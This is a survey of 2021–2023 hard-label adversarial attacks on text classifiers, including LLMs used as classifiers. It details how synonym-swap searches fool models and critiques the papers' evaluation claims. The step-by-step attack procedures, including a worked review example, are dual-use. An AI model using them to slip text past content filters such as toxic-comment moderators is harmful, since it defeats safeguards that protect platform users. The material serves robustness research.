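# Hard-label black-box attacks on text classifiers, 2021 to 2023: the methods and the problems in how they were tested

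## What a hard-label attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of writing and returns one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sports or business for a news story. An adversarial attack changes a text slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label, although a human reader would still give the right one. In a hard-label attack, which some papers call decision-based, the attacker can send texts to the classifier and see the label it returns, but not its confidence scores or the model's internals.

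Researchers build such attacks to test how fragile classifiers are, and sometimes to produce training examples that make them more robust. The hard-label setting interests them because it resembles an outsider's position. For example, *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) describes a social media platform that filters toxic comments without showing users the filter's confidence scores. Between 2021 and 2023, a small group of papers proposed a series of attacks for this setting. Nearly all of these attacks replace a few words with synonyms, and the papers share most of their components, including the source of the synonyms and the datasets. The classifier under attack is called the target model (many papers say victim model), and an altered text that fools it is called an adversarial text.

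### What the attacker can see

Take an invented film review of 20 words, which a classifier correctly labels positive:

> The plot is thin, but the actors are wonderful and the final scene left me smiling all the way home.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients measure how the model's error would change with a small change in each part of the input, so the attacker can find the words that most affect the label in one pass through the model.

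A soft-label (or score-based) attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, but these include a confidence score, so every query gives the attacker information, even if the label doesn't change. Suppose the classifier returns "positive, 0.96" for the review. Without "wonderful" the score drops to 0.71, and without "plot" it drops to 0.95, so the attacker knows to replace "wonderful" first. TextFooler, the soft-label attack that later papers most often compare against, deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by the change in the score, and replaces them from the top of the list until the label flips.

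For a hard-label attacker the same three queries return "positive", "positive" and "positive".

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) also distinguishes transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks it with full access, and hopes that the result also fools the target. This requires knowledge of the training data, which a hard-label attacker doesn't need. The paper also gives a defensive reason for studying label-only attacks. A defender can mask the model's gradients, or add randomness to the model to disrupt estimates based on scores, but must still give the user the final decision.

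How often real services hide their confidence scores is less clear than the papers suggest. Guo, Zhong and colleagues write in *LBA* (2026) that most real-world interfaces return no confidence scores. But Saxena noted in 2020 that the language services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft did return them, and justified the hard-label setting by pointing to finished applications such as the comment filter.

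### Why a label is so little to go on

Most single-word changes don't change the label, so most queries near the original text return the same label the attacker already had. An earlier method that used reinforcement learning to learn word importance did well with confidence scores but badly with only labels. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this may be because the label stays the same for most of the steps from the original text to an adversarial one.

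An experiment by Saxena gives a rough estimate of how often swapping one word for a synonym is enough to change the label. It attacked BERT, a language model from Google that nearly all of these papers attack, and accepted a synonym only if that single swap flipped the label. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 90.4% to 75%, so one swap was enough for about one in six of the reviews it had classified correctly. On long reviews, which offer many more words to try, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 63.2%, or a little over one in four. The other correctly classified reviews needed at least two swaps, and because the first leaves the label unchanged, the attacker can't tell whether it helped.

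The attacker is trying to minimise a step function, which is flat almost everywhere and drops suddenly at the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the usual gradient-based optimisers cannot minimise such a function.

Researchers working on images had found two ways around this before anyone tried them on text. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts across the boundary, with an image of random noise that the classifier already labels differently from the original. Each round takes a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. The results were about as good as those of attacks with full access to the classifier. On the image network VGG-19, the median squared distance from the original was 2.9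 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two gradient-based attacks.

Cheng and colleagues objected that this random walk takes a great many queries and is not guaranteed to converge. They replaced the step function with the distance one must travel from the original image in a chosen direction before the label changes. This distance usually varies continuously with the direction, and an attacker can minimise it by comparing values, without any gradient from the model. Image research on this approach continues, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) is a recent attempt to speed up the search over directions.

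Neither method works on text without modification, because a word can't be changed by one percent the way a pixel can. For example, there are no intermediate steps between "smiling" and "smirking".

### The problem in symbols

Write a text as $x = [w_1, \dots, w_n]$, where $w_i$ is its $i$-th word, and the target model as a function $f$ that returns a label. Each word has a synonym set $S(w_i)$, the list of words that may stand in its place. The set includes $w_i$ itself, so the attacker is always free to leave a word alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, look for the adversarial text $x^*$ that is closest in meaning to the original:

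$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad w'_i \in S(w_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

Other papers define the goal slightly differently. Yu and colleagues minimise the share of changed words instead of maximising similarity. Guo and colleagues maximise fluency as well as similarity, and their constraints include a query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may ask for a label per text.

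If ten words of a review have 50 possible replacements each, there are $51^{10}$ versions of it, or about $10^{17}$. Liu and colleagues allow 1,000 queries for one text, and Guo and colleagues allow 50 in their tightest setting. The attacker can compute the similarity score without querying the classifier, so only the test of whether $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$ counts toward the query limit.

An adversarial text is supposed to keep its true label, but the formula constrains only the label that the model returns. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that an altered image can meet the adversarial criterion even when the new label makes perfect sense to a human. In text, preserving the meaning depends entirely on the synonym sets and Sim.

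**Synonym sets.** Nearly all of these attacks get their synonyms from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word as a point in space. Ordinary word vectors are based on the contexts in which words appear, so "good" and "bad", which appear in similar sentences, end up close together. This makes them unsuitable for an attack that must preserve meaning. In 2016 Mrkšić and colleagues published counter-fitted vectors, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues still give this as their reason for using them in *PivotAttack* (2026). The usual synonym set is a word's 50 nearest neighbours in this space, though Yu and colleagues use only four.

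The attacker then removes candidates with the wrong part of speech, so that nouns replace nouns and verbs replace verbs. In Saxena's example "she may not be real, but the laughs are", a coarse filter allowed "kidding" to replace "laughs", while a finer one, which also separates singular from plural and past from present, produced "chuckles". Human judges rated the grammar of the texts 4.3 out of 5 with the fine filter and 4.1 with the coarse one, compared with 4.5 for the originals. The fine filter also made the attack slightly weaker, leaving BERT with 45.9% accuracy on short reviews instead of 42.3%.

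Replacing a word with a near neighbour that has the right part of speech can still change the meaning of a sentence. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, give an example in which the attack turns "ski resorts" into "skating resorts". The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another about ski resorts, and the replacement changed its answer from yes to undecided, which is arguably the correct answer for the new pair of sentences.

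**The similarity score.** Sim almost always comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that Cer and colleagues released in 2018. It converts a text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') = \cos\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x), \mathrm{Enc}(x')\big) = \frac{\mathrm{Enc}(x) \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(x')}{\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x') \rVert}.$$

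A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. A high score may not mean that a reader would find the same meaning in both texts.

### The plan that most of these attacks share

Maheshwary and colleagues applied the idea behind the Boundary Attack to word substitution. Their attack appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the AAAI conference in 2021, and later papers call it HLBB, HLGA or HLA. It has three steps. Most of its successors kept the first step and changed the third or the details of the second.

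1. **Find a starting text.** The attacker replaces words at random with random members of their synonym sets until the label flips. The result fools the model but reads badly.
2. **Restore original words.** The attacker puts original words back, one at a time, as long as the text still fools the model.
3. **Improve what remains.** The attacker looks for better substitutes for the words that are still changed, and keeps a substitute if it raises the similarity and the label stays wrong. HLBB does this with a genetic algorithm, which breeds a population of candidate texts; its successors use other searches.

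Starting from a text that the classifier already mislabels solves much of the problem of how little a label reveals. Near the original text, almost no word swap changes the label, but replacing a few words of an adversarial text will often change it back. Yu and colleagues base their whole method on this difference. After the first step, the attacker also always has a text that works, and so can stop whenever the query budget runs out.

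The random start is crude. Liu and colleagues tested it on WordCNN, a small neural network, and found that it changed 31% to 43% of the words, depending on the dataset, with similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.35. Their finished attack changed 3% to 11%, and most of that improvement came from restoring words. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the random start changed 38.6% of the words, the attack without its final optimisation changed 7.9%, and the full attack changed 6.3%.

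Liu and colleagues explain that the first step of the plan determines whether the model is fooled, while the other two affect only the quality of the adversarial text. This matters for every comparison between these attacks, because two attacks with the same random start fool the model on the same texts unless a further rule discards some of the results.

The plan is still standard. Guo and colleagues, writing in July 2026, give the same random start to every hard-label attack they test, including their own. Liang and colleagues call this an "outside-in" search and say it wastes queries working back from a heavily altered text. They work "inside-out" instead, starting with the original text, looking for the small group of words that the label depends on, and attacking those words.

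### The plan on one review

This example uses the same invented review, and the classifier's labels are also invented. The attacker swaps words in random order and asks for the label after each swap. The label stays positive when "actors" becomes "performers", "thin" becomes "skinny", "final" becomes "closing" and "wonderful" becomes "wondrous". On the fifth query, after "smiling" becomes "smirking", the label changes to negative.

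Next the attacker tries restoring each of the five words on its own, which takes five more queries. The label stays negative when "actors", "thin" or "final" is restored, but returns to positive when "wonderful" or "smiling" is, so the attack needs both of those changes. The attacker then restores the other three words one after another, in the order that gains the most similarity, and checks the label each time. This brings the total to 13 queries.

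Two changed words are left. The attacker tries replacing "wondrous" with "marvellous", which scores closer to the original. The label stays negative, so the attacker keeps the new word. Replacing "smirking" with "grinning" also scores closer, but the label goes back to positive, so the attacker keeps "smirking".

| Stage | Text, with changed words in bold | Label | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
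| Original | The plot is thin, but the actors are wonderful and the final scene left me smiling all the way home. | positive | 0 of 20 |
| Starting text | The plot is **skinny**, but the **performers** are **wondrous** and the **closing** scene left me **smirking** all the way home. | negative | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Original words restored | The plot is thin, but the actors are **wondrous** and the final scene left me **smirking** all the way home. | negative | 2 of 20 (10%) |
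| Remaining words improved | The plot is thin, but the actors are **marvellous** and the final scene left me **smirking** all the way home. | negative | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Most readers would still call the last version a good review, if a slightly odd one.

### How researchers score an attack

Suppose there are $N$ test texts, the target model labels $N_c$ of them correctly, and the attack fools the model on $N_a$ of those. Then

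$$\text{original accuracy} = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{N_c - N_a}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_a}{N_c}.$$

A low after-attack accuracy therefore means a high success rate, and either can be calculated from the other if the original accuracy is known. Saxena defines the success rate in words as the difference between the two accuracies. For WordCNN on short reviews, accuracy fell from 78% to 18.9%, a difference of 59.1 points, but Saxena's tables give a success rate of 75.8%, which is the difference divided by the original accuracy. Each paper's limits also affect what counts towards $N_a$. Maheshwary and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both reject adversarial texts with more than 25% of the words changed.

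The remaining measures describe the quality of the adversarial texts. The perturbation rate is the share of words that differ from the original:

$$\mathrm{Pert}(x, x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(w'_i \neq w_i),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Two changed words in a 20-word review give 2/20, or 10%. Semantic similarity is the USE cosine from above, this time as a result to report instead of a quantity to maximise. Several of the attacks thus have the very score that they optimise as one of their marks.

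For grammar, the usual tool is LanguageTool, an automatic checker. If $g(x)$ is the rate of grammatical errors that it finds in a text, the grammatical error increase is

$$\Delta G = g(x') - g(x).$$

Some papers add perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text that the language model splits into $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_T$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\Big).$$

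Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. A perplexity of 200 means that the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely next tokens. Perplexity depends on the language model used to compute it, so the figures from Guo and colleagues, who use GPT-2, are not directly comparable with those from Liu and colleagues, who use GPT-2 Large.

Researchers average all the quality measures over the successful adversarial texts only, so an attack that fails on every difficult text can still score well on quality. When Guo and colleagues tested attacks on short reviews with 50 queries, TextFooler changed 11.4% of the words, fewer than any hard-label attack, but it fooled BERT on 13.7% of the texts, compared with 90.7% for the hard-label attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore leave attacks with such low success rates out of their quality comparison.

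### The usual datasets and target models

Many papers use the same few public datasets. The lengths below are average word counts from Maheshwary and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 20 |
| IMDB | sentiment of long film reviews | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 152 |
| AG News | topic of news stories | 4 | 43 |
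| Yahoo Answers | topic of questions with their top answers | 10 | 150 |
| SNLI | entailment between two sentences | 3 | 8 |
| MNLI | entailment, in texts of several genres | 3 | 10 |

In the entailment tasks, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In the printed examples, the attacks change words only in the hypothesis. MNLI has two test sets, one that matches the genres of the training data and one that does not. Papers differ in how they measure text length. Liang and colleagues give 133 words for Yelp and 20 for SNLI, probably because they count both sentences in SNLI. A typical test uses 1,000 texts from each dataset, though Guo and colleagues use 500.

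The number of words an attack can change at a given perturbation rate depends on the length of the text. One changed word is 5% of an average MR review but less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review. A 25% limit allows two changes in an eight-word SNLI hypothesis, five in an average MR review and 53 in an average IMDB review.

Three target models are standard. WordCNN is a convolutional network that slides windows of three, four and five words across the text. WordLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. BERT is a transformer that Google trained on large amounts of general text. Researchers fine-tune it for each task, usually in its 12-layer version. In tests by Maheshwary and colleagues, the three models differ most on MR, where their original accuracies are 78% for WordCNN, 80.7% for WordLSTM and 86% for BERT. On IMDB they are within a point of each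 other.

All three were modest models even in 2021. The 2026 papers add language models that people might use as classifiers, although these too are small or dated. Liang and colleagues attack versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with one to one and a half billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues attack LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a GPT-4o model. A larger model is not always harder to fool. With 50 queries on MR, the shared random start fooled BERT on 91% of the texts, Vicuna on 97% and the GPT-4o model on 72%. With 200 queries on Yelp, the rates were 97%, 75% and 51%. Against the GPT-4o model, even the best attack left about a fifth of the words changed, twice the rate in the invented review. On Yahoo Answers, with 100 queries, the attack of Liang and colleagues succeeded on 39.7% of the texts against BERT and on 93.5% against a Qwen2.5 model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. However, that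 Qwen2.5 model had labelled only 23.7% of the texts correctly before the attack.

### Earlier label-only attacks on text

Maheshwary and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to explore the hard-label setting for language. Two earlier works qualify this claim, one of which their paper mentions.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem of discrete words by searching in a continuous space. They trained a generative adversarial network on a large collection of sentences. Such a network has two parts, a generator that produces examples and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator turns any point in the continuous space into a sentence, and a further network, the inverter, maps a sentence to its point. The attack samples points around the original sentence's point, 100 at a time in the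 text experiments, and moves farther out until one of them produces a sentence that the target model labels differently. It needs only the target model's labels.

They tried it on SNLI. With a premise about a man grilling, changing the hypothesis from "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog" switched one classifier's label from contradiction to entailment. Against another classifier, the search produced "A man is winning a race". The attack doesn't require the new sentence to use synonyms of the original words, so it can produce a different statement altogether. Maheshwary and colleagues call this the only relevant earlier decision-based attack, and object that such networks are hard to train and need access to training data. They also list it as a baseline. On SNLI, against the InferSent classifier, it succeeded on 69.6% of the texts and their own attack on 96.6%.

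Saxena's TextDecepter, from August 2020, is much more similar to the later attacks, but Maheshwary and colleagues do not cite it. Saxena also claims that there was no prior work, and does not cite Zhao and colleagues. TextDecepter replaces words with their neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, filters the candidates by part of speech, and uses only the target model's labels. To get more information from those labels, it sends the model parts of the text as well as the whole. It first gets a label for each sentence separately. Then it takes the sentences that already have the opposite label and adds the others back, singly and in combinations, to find which ones change the label back. The attack uses these combinations as a makeshift score. If a synonym cannot flip the label of the whole review but flips that of its own sentence or one of the combinations, the attack counts that as progress.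 At the end, it restores every original word that it can without losing the flipped label, as the later attacks also do.

With the mixtures, BERT's accuracy fell to 42.4% on short reviews and 30.9% on long ones, compared with 75% and 63.2% with single swaps alone. The method assumes that the sentiments of separate sentences simply add up, and in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each additional sentence. Like the method of Zhao and colleagues, it starts from the original text and searches outwards. Maheshwary and colleagues appear to have been the first to try the reverse on language, starting from a text that already fools the model and working back towards the original.

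## The 2021 genetic search attack (HLBB)

Maheshwary and colleagues built the HLBB attack on this reversal. HLBB became the usual baseline for later hard-label attacks. Its adversarial texts change few words, but finding them takes thousands of queries.

### Finding a starting text and trimming it

The attack first picks 30% of the positions in a text at random. It replaces the words there one at a time with random synonyms, drawn from the usual sets of up to 50 words each, and leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged. It queries the target model after every swap and stops as soon as the label changes. If the label is still correct after the last chosen position, the attack has no adversarial text to improve and fails on that text.

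Later attacks may use this random start with fewer restrictions. Guo and colleagues write that theirs replaces words until the label changes, and they state no limit on the number of words replaced.

The attack then restores original words. It tries each restoration on its own and lists those that leave the label wrong. It ranks these by how similar the resulting text is to the original, then applies them permanently in that order, using one query for each. When a restoration brings back the correct label, the attack undoes it and ends the step, even if a word further down the list could still have been restored. If the random start changed $k$ words, this step takes at most $2k$ queries, or about 86 for an average IMDB review.

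### Why similarity can guide the search

A genetic algorithm scores the fitness of every candidate in its population and breeds new candidates from the fitter ones. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues had already used one against text classifiers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), but their attack needed the model's confidence scores. Its fitness score was the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants. The population starts close to the original text, and the search raises this probability until the label changes. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and 70% of SNLI pairs.

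That fitness function is useless to an attacker who sees only labels. Every candidate near the original would score zero, so the algorithm could not rank them until one happened to flip the label, which would end the search.

HLBB starts its genetic search from a text that already fools the model. What remains to improve is the text's closeness to the original, which the attacker can measure without the target model. In the notation used earlier, the search maximises

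$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') + \delta(x'), \qquad \delta(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') \neq f(x), \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attack uses the label only to check whether a candidate is admissible, then ranks the admissible candidates by similarity. Each query therefore needs only a yes-or-no answer, which a hard label provides.

The fitness contains almost no information about the target model. Two adversarial texts with the same similarity get the same fitness, even if only one of them would still fool the model with another word restored to the original. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize earlier hard-label attacks for using labels only to evaluate candidates and not to learn which words affect the model's prediction.

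### The genetic search

Mutation works on one changed position at a time. The attack first tries restoring the original word and keeps it if the label stays wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym and discards the versions that the model labels correctly. From the rest it keeps the version most similar to the original text, if it is at least as similar as the current one. A single mutation can take 51 queries. An attacker could save many of them by computing the similarities first and querying the model only for synonyms that would be an improvement.

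To build its first population, the attack mutates the trimmed text once at each changed position, which gives one candidate per position. Each generation then has four steps:

1. The attack sets aside the candidate most similar to the original, and copies it unchanged into the next generation. The best result so far can therefore never get worse.
2. It draws two parents at random, with a preference for fitter candidates.
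3. It crosses the parents 29 times. At every position, a child takes the word of one parent or the other at random. The attack discards children that no longer fool the model or that are less similar to the original than the best candidate.
4. It mutates each remaining child at one random position, unless that position already has its original word back.

The population size is 30. The search runs for at most 100 generations and may mutate each position at most 25 times.

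In the invented film review, "wondrous" and "smirking" were still in the text after the restoring step. Suppose mutation produces one candidate with "marvellous" in place of "wondrous" and another with "beaming" in place of "smirking", and both still fool the model. Crossing them can give a child with both of the better words. The attack still has to check the child's label, because two changes that fool the model separately may not fool it together.

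The preference for fitter parents is very weak. A candidate with similarity $z_i$ becomes a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Similarity cannot exceed 1, so all candidates have nearly equal probabilities of becoming parents. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one with 0.8, since $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. Most of the improvement must therefore come from mutation and from discarding weak children.

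The limit on mutations may also matter more than the limit on generations. An average IMDB review has about 13 changed words left after the restoring step, which allows 325 mutations. The search can make up to 29 mutations per generation, so it could use them all in about a dozen generations. After that, it could only recombine what it had.

### Results on seven datasets

Maheshwary and colleagues tested HLBB on the seven datasets described earlier, using 1,000 texts from each. They attacked WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT on the classification tasks. On the entailment tasks, they attacked BERT and two older neural networks for comparing pairs of sentences, InferSent and ESIM.

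The table gives their results on BERT, next to their figures for TextFooler. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After TextFooler | After HLBB | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, HLBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| IMDB | 90.0 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 3.13 |
| Yelp | 96.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 13.9 | 6.37 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
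| Yahoo Answers | 79.1 | 18.2 | 8.0 | 17.7 | 4.5 |
| SNLI | 89.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 85.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 13.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 82.1 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 12.71 |

On AG News, HLBB cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 5.8% by changing 12.2% of the words, or about five words per story. On IMDB, it cut accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing 3.13% of the words, or about seven words in a 215-word review. Human evaluators still assigned the original label to more than 90% of the altered IMDB and SNLI texts they saw.

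Texts that HLBB had altered to fool one model were also tested on others, because an attack that transfers would spare an attacker from querying the second model. Most of the IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT did not transfer. WordCNN labelled 85.0% of them correctly, and WordLSTM 86.9%. The SNLI texts altered to fool BERT transferred better, with ESIM correctly labelling 53.0% and InferSent 38.5%.

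Retraining BERT on adversarial texts made it somewhat harder to attack. The HLBB paper reports that retraining with texts generated from a tenth of the IMDB and SNLI training data raised after-attack accuracy by 15% and the perturbation rate by 10%. However, Alzantot and colleagues had earlier retrained an IMDB classifier on 1,000 adversarial reviews and found no gain in robustness against their own attack.

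### The comparison with TextFooler

Maheshwary and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that, compared with TextFooler, HLBB reduces after-attack accuracy by at least 32% and the perturbation rate by at least 33% "across all datasets and target models". Such an improvement would be striking, since TextFooler uses confidence scores and HLBB doesn't.

Counting the two MNLI test sets separately, there are 24 combinations of dataset and model. HLBB left the lower accuracy in 18 of them, and two were ties. TextFooler did better in the other four:

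| Dataset and model | Accuracy after TextFooler | Accuracy after HLBB |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| SNLI, InferSent | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Yelp, WordLSTM | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| AG News, WordLSTM | 3.8% | 4.1% |

These gaps are small, at most about a dozen texts in a thousand, but the claimed reduction of 32% appears in only half of the 24 combinations. The claim about perturbation is better supported. HLBB changed fewer words in every combination except SNLI with InferSent, though the reduction was often much less than a third, such as about 10% on SNLI with BERT.

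A larger problem is that TextFooler accepts a replacement only if the USE similarity stays above a threshold, whereas HLBB maximises similarity but sets no minimum. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, also tested it against BERT without the threshold. BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI, both lower than with HLBB. It fell only to 11.2% on IMDB and 7.9% on MNLI, where HLBB brought accuracy much lower. HLBB also changed fewer words than this unrestricted TextFooler on all four datasets.

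Even this comparison is rough. HLBB replaces at most 30% of the words at the start, and its evaluation discards results with more than 25% changed, while TextFooler has neither limit. Most of the TextFooler accuracy figures in the HLBB paper also seem to be copied from the TextFooler paper, because the two papers' figures match on every dataset they share. The papers report slightly different accuracies for the target models before the attack in a few cases, such as 90.9% and 90.0% for BERT on IMDB, so the models or test texts may not have been quite the same.

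The paper similarly claims that HLBB had a 10% higher success rate than PSO on IMDB and SNLI and changed fewer words. PSO is a soft-label attack that uses particle swarm optimisation, another population-based search. The 10% is roughly the average of four very different gaps. On IMDB, the two attacks' success rates were within 0.2 points of each other, with PSO slightly ahead on WordLSTM. On SNLI, HLBB succeeded on 94.8% of the texts against BERT and PSO on 78.9%, but HLBB changed 16.7% of the words and PSO 11.7%. PSO's 11.7% is an average over only the texts on which it succeeded, so it doesn't show that PSO changes fewer words than HLBB on the same texts.

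PSO also takes its replacements from HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, so the two attacks were choosing from different words. A later paper by the HLBB team, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, September 2021), argued that researchers should compare search methods only on the same set of allowed replacements and constraints. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or from looser rules. By that standard, the HLBB results show that labels alone are enough for a strong attack, but not that HLBB's search is better than those of the soft-label attacks.

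### Which step does the work

Maheshwary and colleagues ran the attack on BERT with steps removed to see what each step contributes. Each cell gives the share of words changed, followed by the USE similarity to the original text.

| Steps used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| Random start, restoring | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
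| Random start, genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

In an average IMDB review, the random start changes about 43 words. Restoring cuts this to 13, and the genetic search to seven. Restoring thus accounts for 83% of the total reduction on IMDB and Yelp, and 76% on SNLI. (The SNLI starting figure is above the 30% limit, possibly because the attack rounds up: three words out of eight is 37.5%.)

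The genetic search can do most of this work without a separate restoring step, and alone it changes slightly fewer words than restoring alone. But its mutations try the original word first, so it restores words too. The separate step mainly saves time. The authors found that without it, the genetic search ran at least five times slower and often got stuck on a text that no single change could improve.

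The genetic search's contribution looks larger when measured by similarity, especially on short texts. On SNLI, restoring original words raised similarity only from 0.22 to 0.26, and the genetic search then raised it to 0.45. When a hypothesis has eight words and one or two must change, the choice of synonym matters more than restoring one more word.

According to the paper's text, the genetic search reduces the share of words changed by an average of 4.4 percentage points, but the reductions for the three datasets in its table average 3.4 points.

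In another test, the random start could use any word in the vocabulary instead of only synonyms. This raised the share of words changed in the finished texts from 10.7% to 18.0% on MR and from 6.7% to 15.3% on Yelp, but only from 3.1% to 3.7% on IMDB. The later steps therefore don't always remove the effects of a bad start.

### How many queries it needs

Maheshwary and colleagues give no query counts for HLBB. The earlier TextFooler paper did report them for its own attack, which averaged 166 queries against BERT on MR, 357 on AG News, 827 on Yelp and 1,134 on IMDB.

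The published settings imply a ceiling for HLBB's genetic search. If $k$ words are still changed when it begins, it can make up to $25k$ mutations of 51 queries each, plus 29 label checks in each of 100 generations:

$$25k \times 51 + 29 \times 100 = 1{,}275k + 2{,}900.$$

That comes to 5,450 queries for the invented review, which has two changed words, and 19,475 for an average IMDB review, which has 13. Real totals should be lower, because the part-of-speech filter shrinks the synonym sets and the attack stops mutating a position once it has restored the original word there.

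*TextLeak* (Hu and Zhan, 2024), a paper in Chinese that proposes an attack that needs fewer queries, gives the best available measurement of HLBB run to completion. It compares the new attack with three earlier ones on WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT, using 1,000 texts from each of the five classification datasets. HLBB, which the paper calls POA (population-based optimisation algorithm), averaged 7,006 queries per successful attack, while TextLeak averaged 368, or 5.25% as many.

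POA is HLBB, since they cite the AAAI paper for it, but they describe it inaccurately. They write that crossover exchanges sentences between candidates and mutation swaps a random word for a synonym, whereas HLBB mixes candidates word by word and searches the whole synonym set for the best replacement. They reproduced the baselines themselves, and if their version of HLBB followed their description, HLBB itself may not need exactly 7,006. That figure is still well within the range HLBB's settings allow, and it is about 15 times TextFooler's average over the same three models and four of the five datasets.

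An attacker may not be able to send that many queries. Hu and Zhan give the example of ParallelDots, a commercial text-analysis service that limited users to 6,000 queries a day. An average HLBB attack on a single text would exceed that limit and need a second day.

Other researchers agree that the genetic search is inefficient. Liu and colleagues blame the large set of candidates it maintains in every iteration. Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TextHoaxer*, object that earlier hard-label attacks assume a target model with no limit on queries. The researchers who developed HLBB list it among the genetic and swarm attacks that they call "extremely slow" in their September 2021 paper. When Guo and colleagues stopped HLBB after 1,000 queries per text, its altered IMDB texts still had 18.8% of their words changed, six times the figure in the original paper.

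TextLeak drops the genetic search. It makes three random starting texts, restores original words in each, and picks the one that ends with the fewest changes. It then goes back to the starting version of that text, makes four variations by swapping or restoring up to 20% of the words, and restores original words in each. It returns whichever of the seven restored texts has the fewest changed words.

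This simple method changed 8.3% of the words on average, the same as HLBB, and succeeded on 96.0% of the texts, compared with 98.1% for HLBB. That fits the ablation, in which restoring original words accounted for most of the improvement. If the aim is only to change few words, repeating the simple steps from several starting points seems to work about as well as one long genetic search. But Hu and Zhan don't compare the attacks on semantic similarity, which HLBB's genetic search maximises. TextLeak requires a similarity of at least 0.6 and then counts only changed words, so HLBB may still choose better synonyms for the words it changes.

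## TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and PAT: search guided by word vectors (2022 to 2023)

The next attacks aimed to use fewer queries by working out the direction in which a word should change, instead of trying its synonyms one by one. Muchao Ye and Fenglong Ma of Pennsylvania State University, with several colleagues, published three of them: TextHoaxer at the AAAI conference in 2022, LeapAttack at the KDD conference later that year, and PAT at KDD in 2023. All three use HLBB's synonym sets and a similar random start, but they improve a single altered text, while HLBB evolves a population of 30.

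### Words as points in a space

In a space of word vectors, replacing "smiling" with "smirking" is a move from one point to another. Subtracting the first word's vector from the second's gives a difference vector, which represents the length and direction of the move. If an attacker can tell that moves in a certain direction help, they can try only the synonyms in that direction.

Each attack repeats the same three steps. It represents word changes as difference vectors, estimates a useful direction from a few trial texts, and picks a real synonym that fits the estimate. The last step is needed because most points in the vector space don't correspond to a word.

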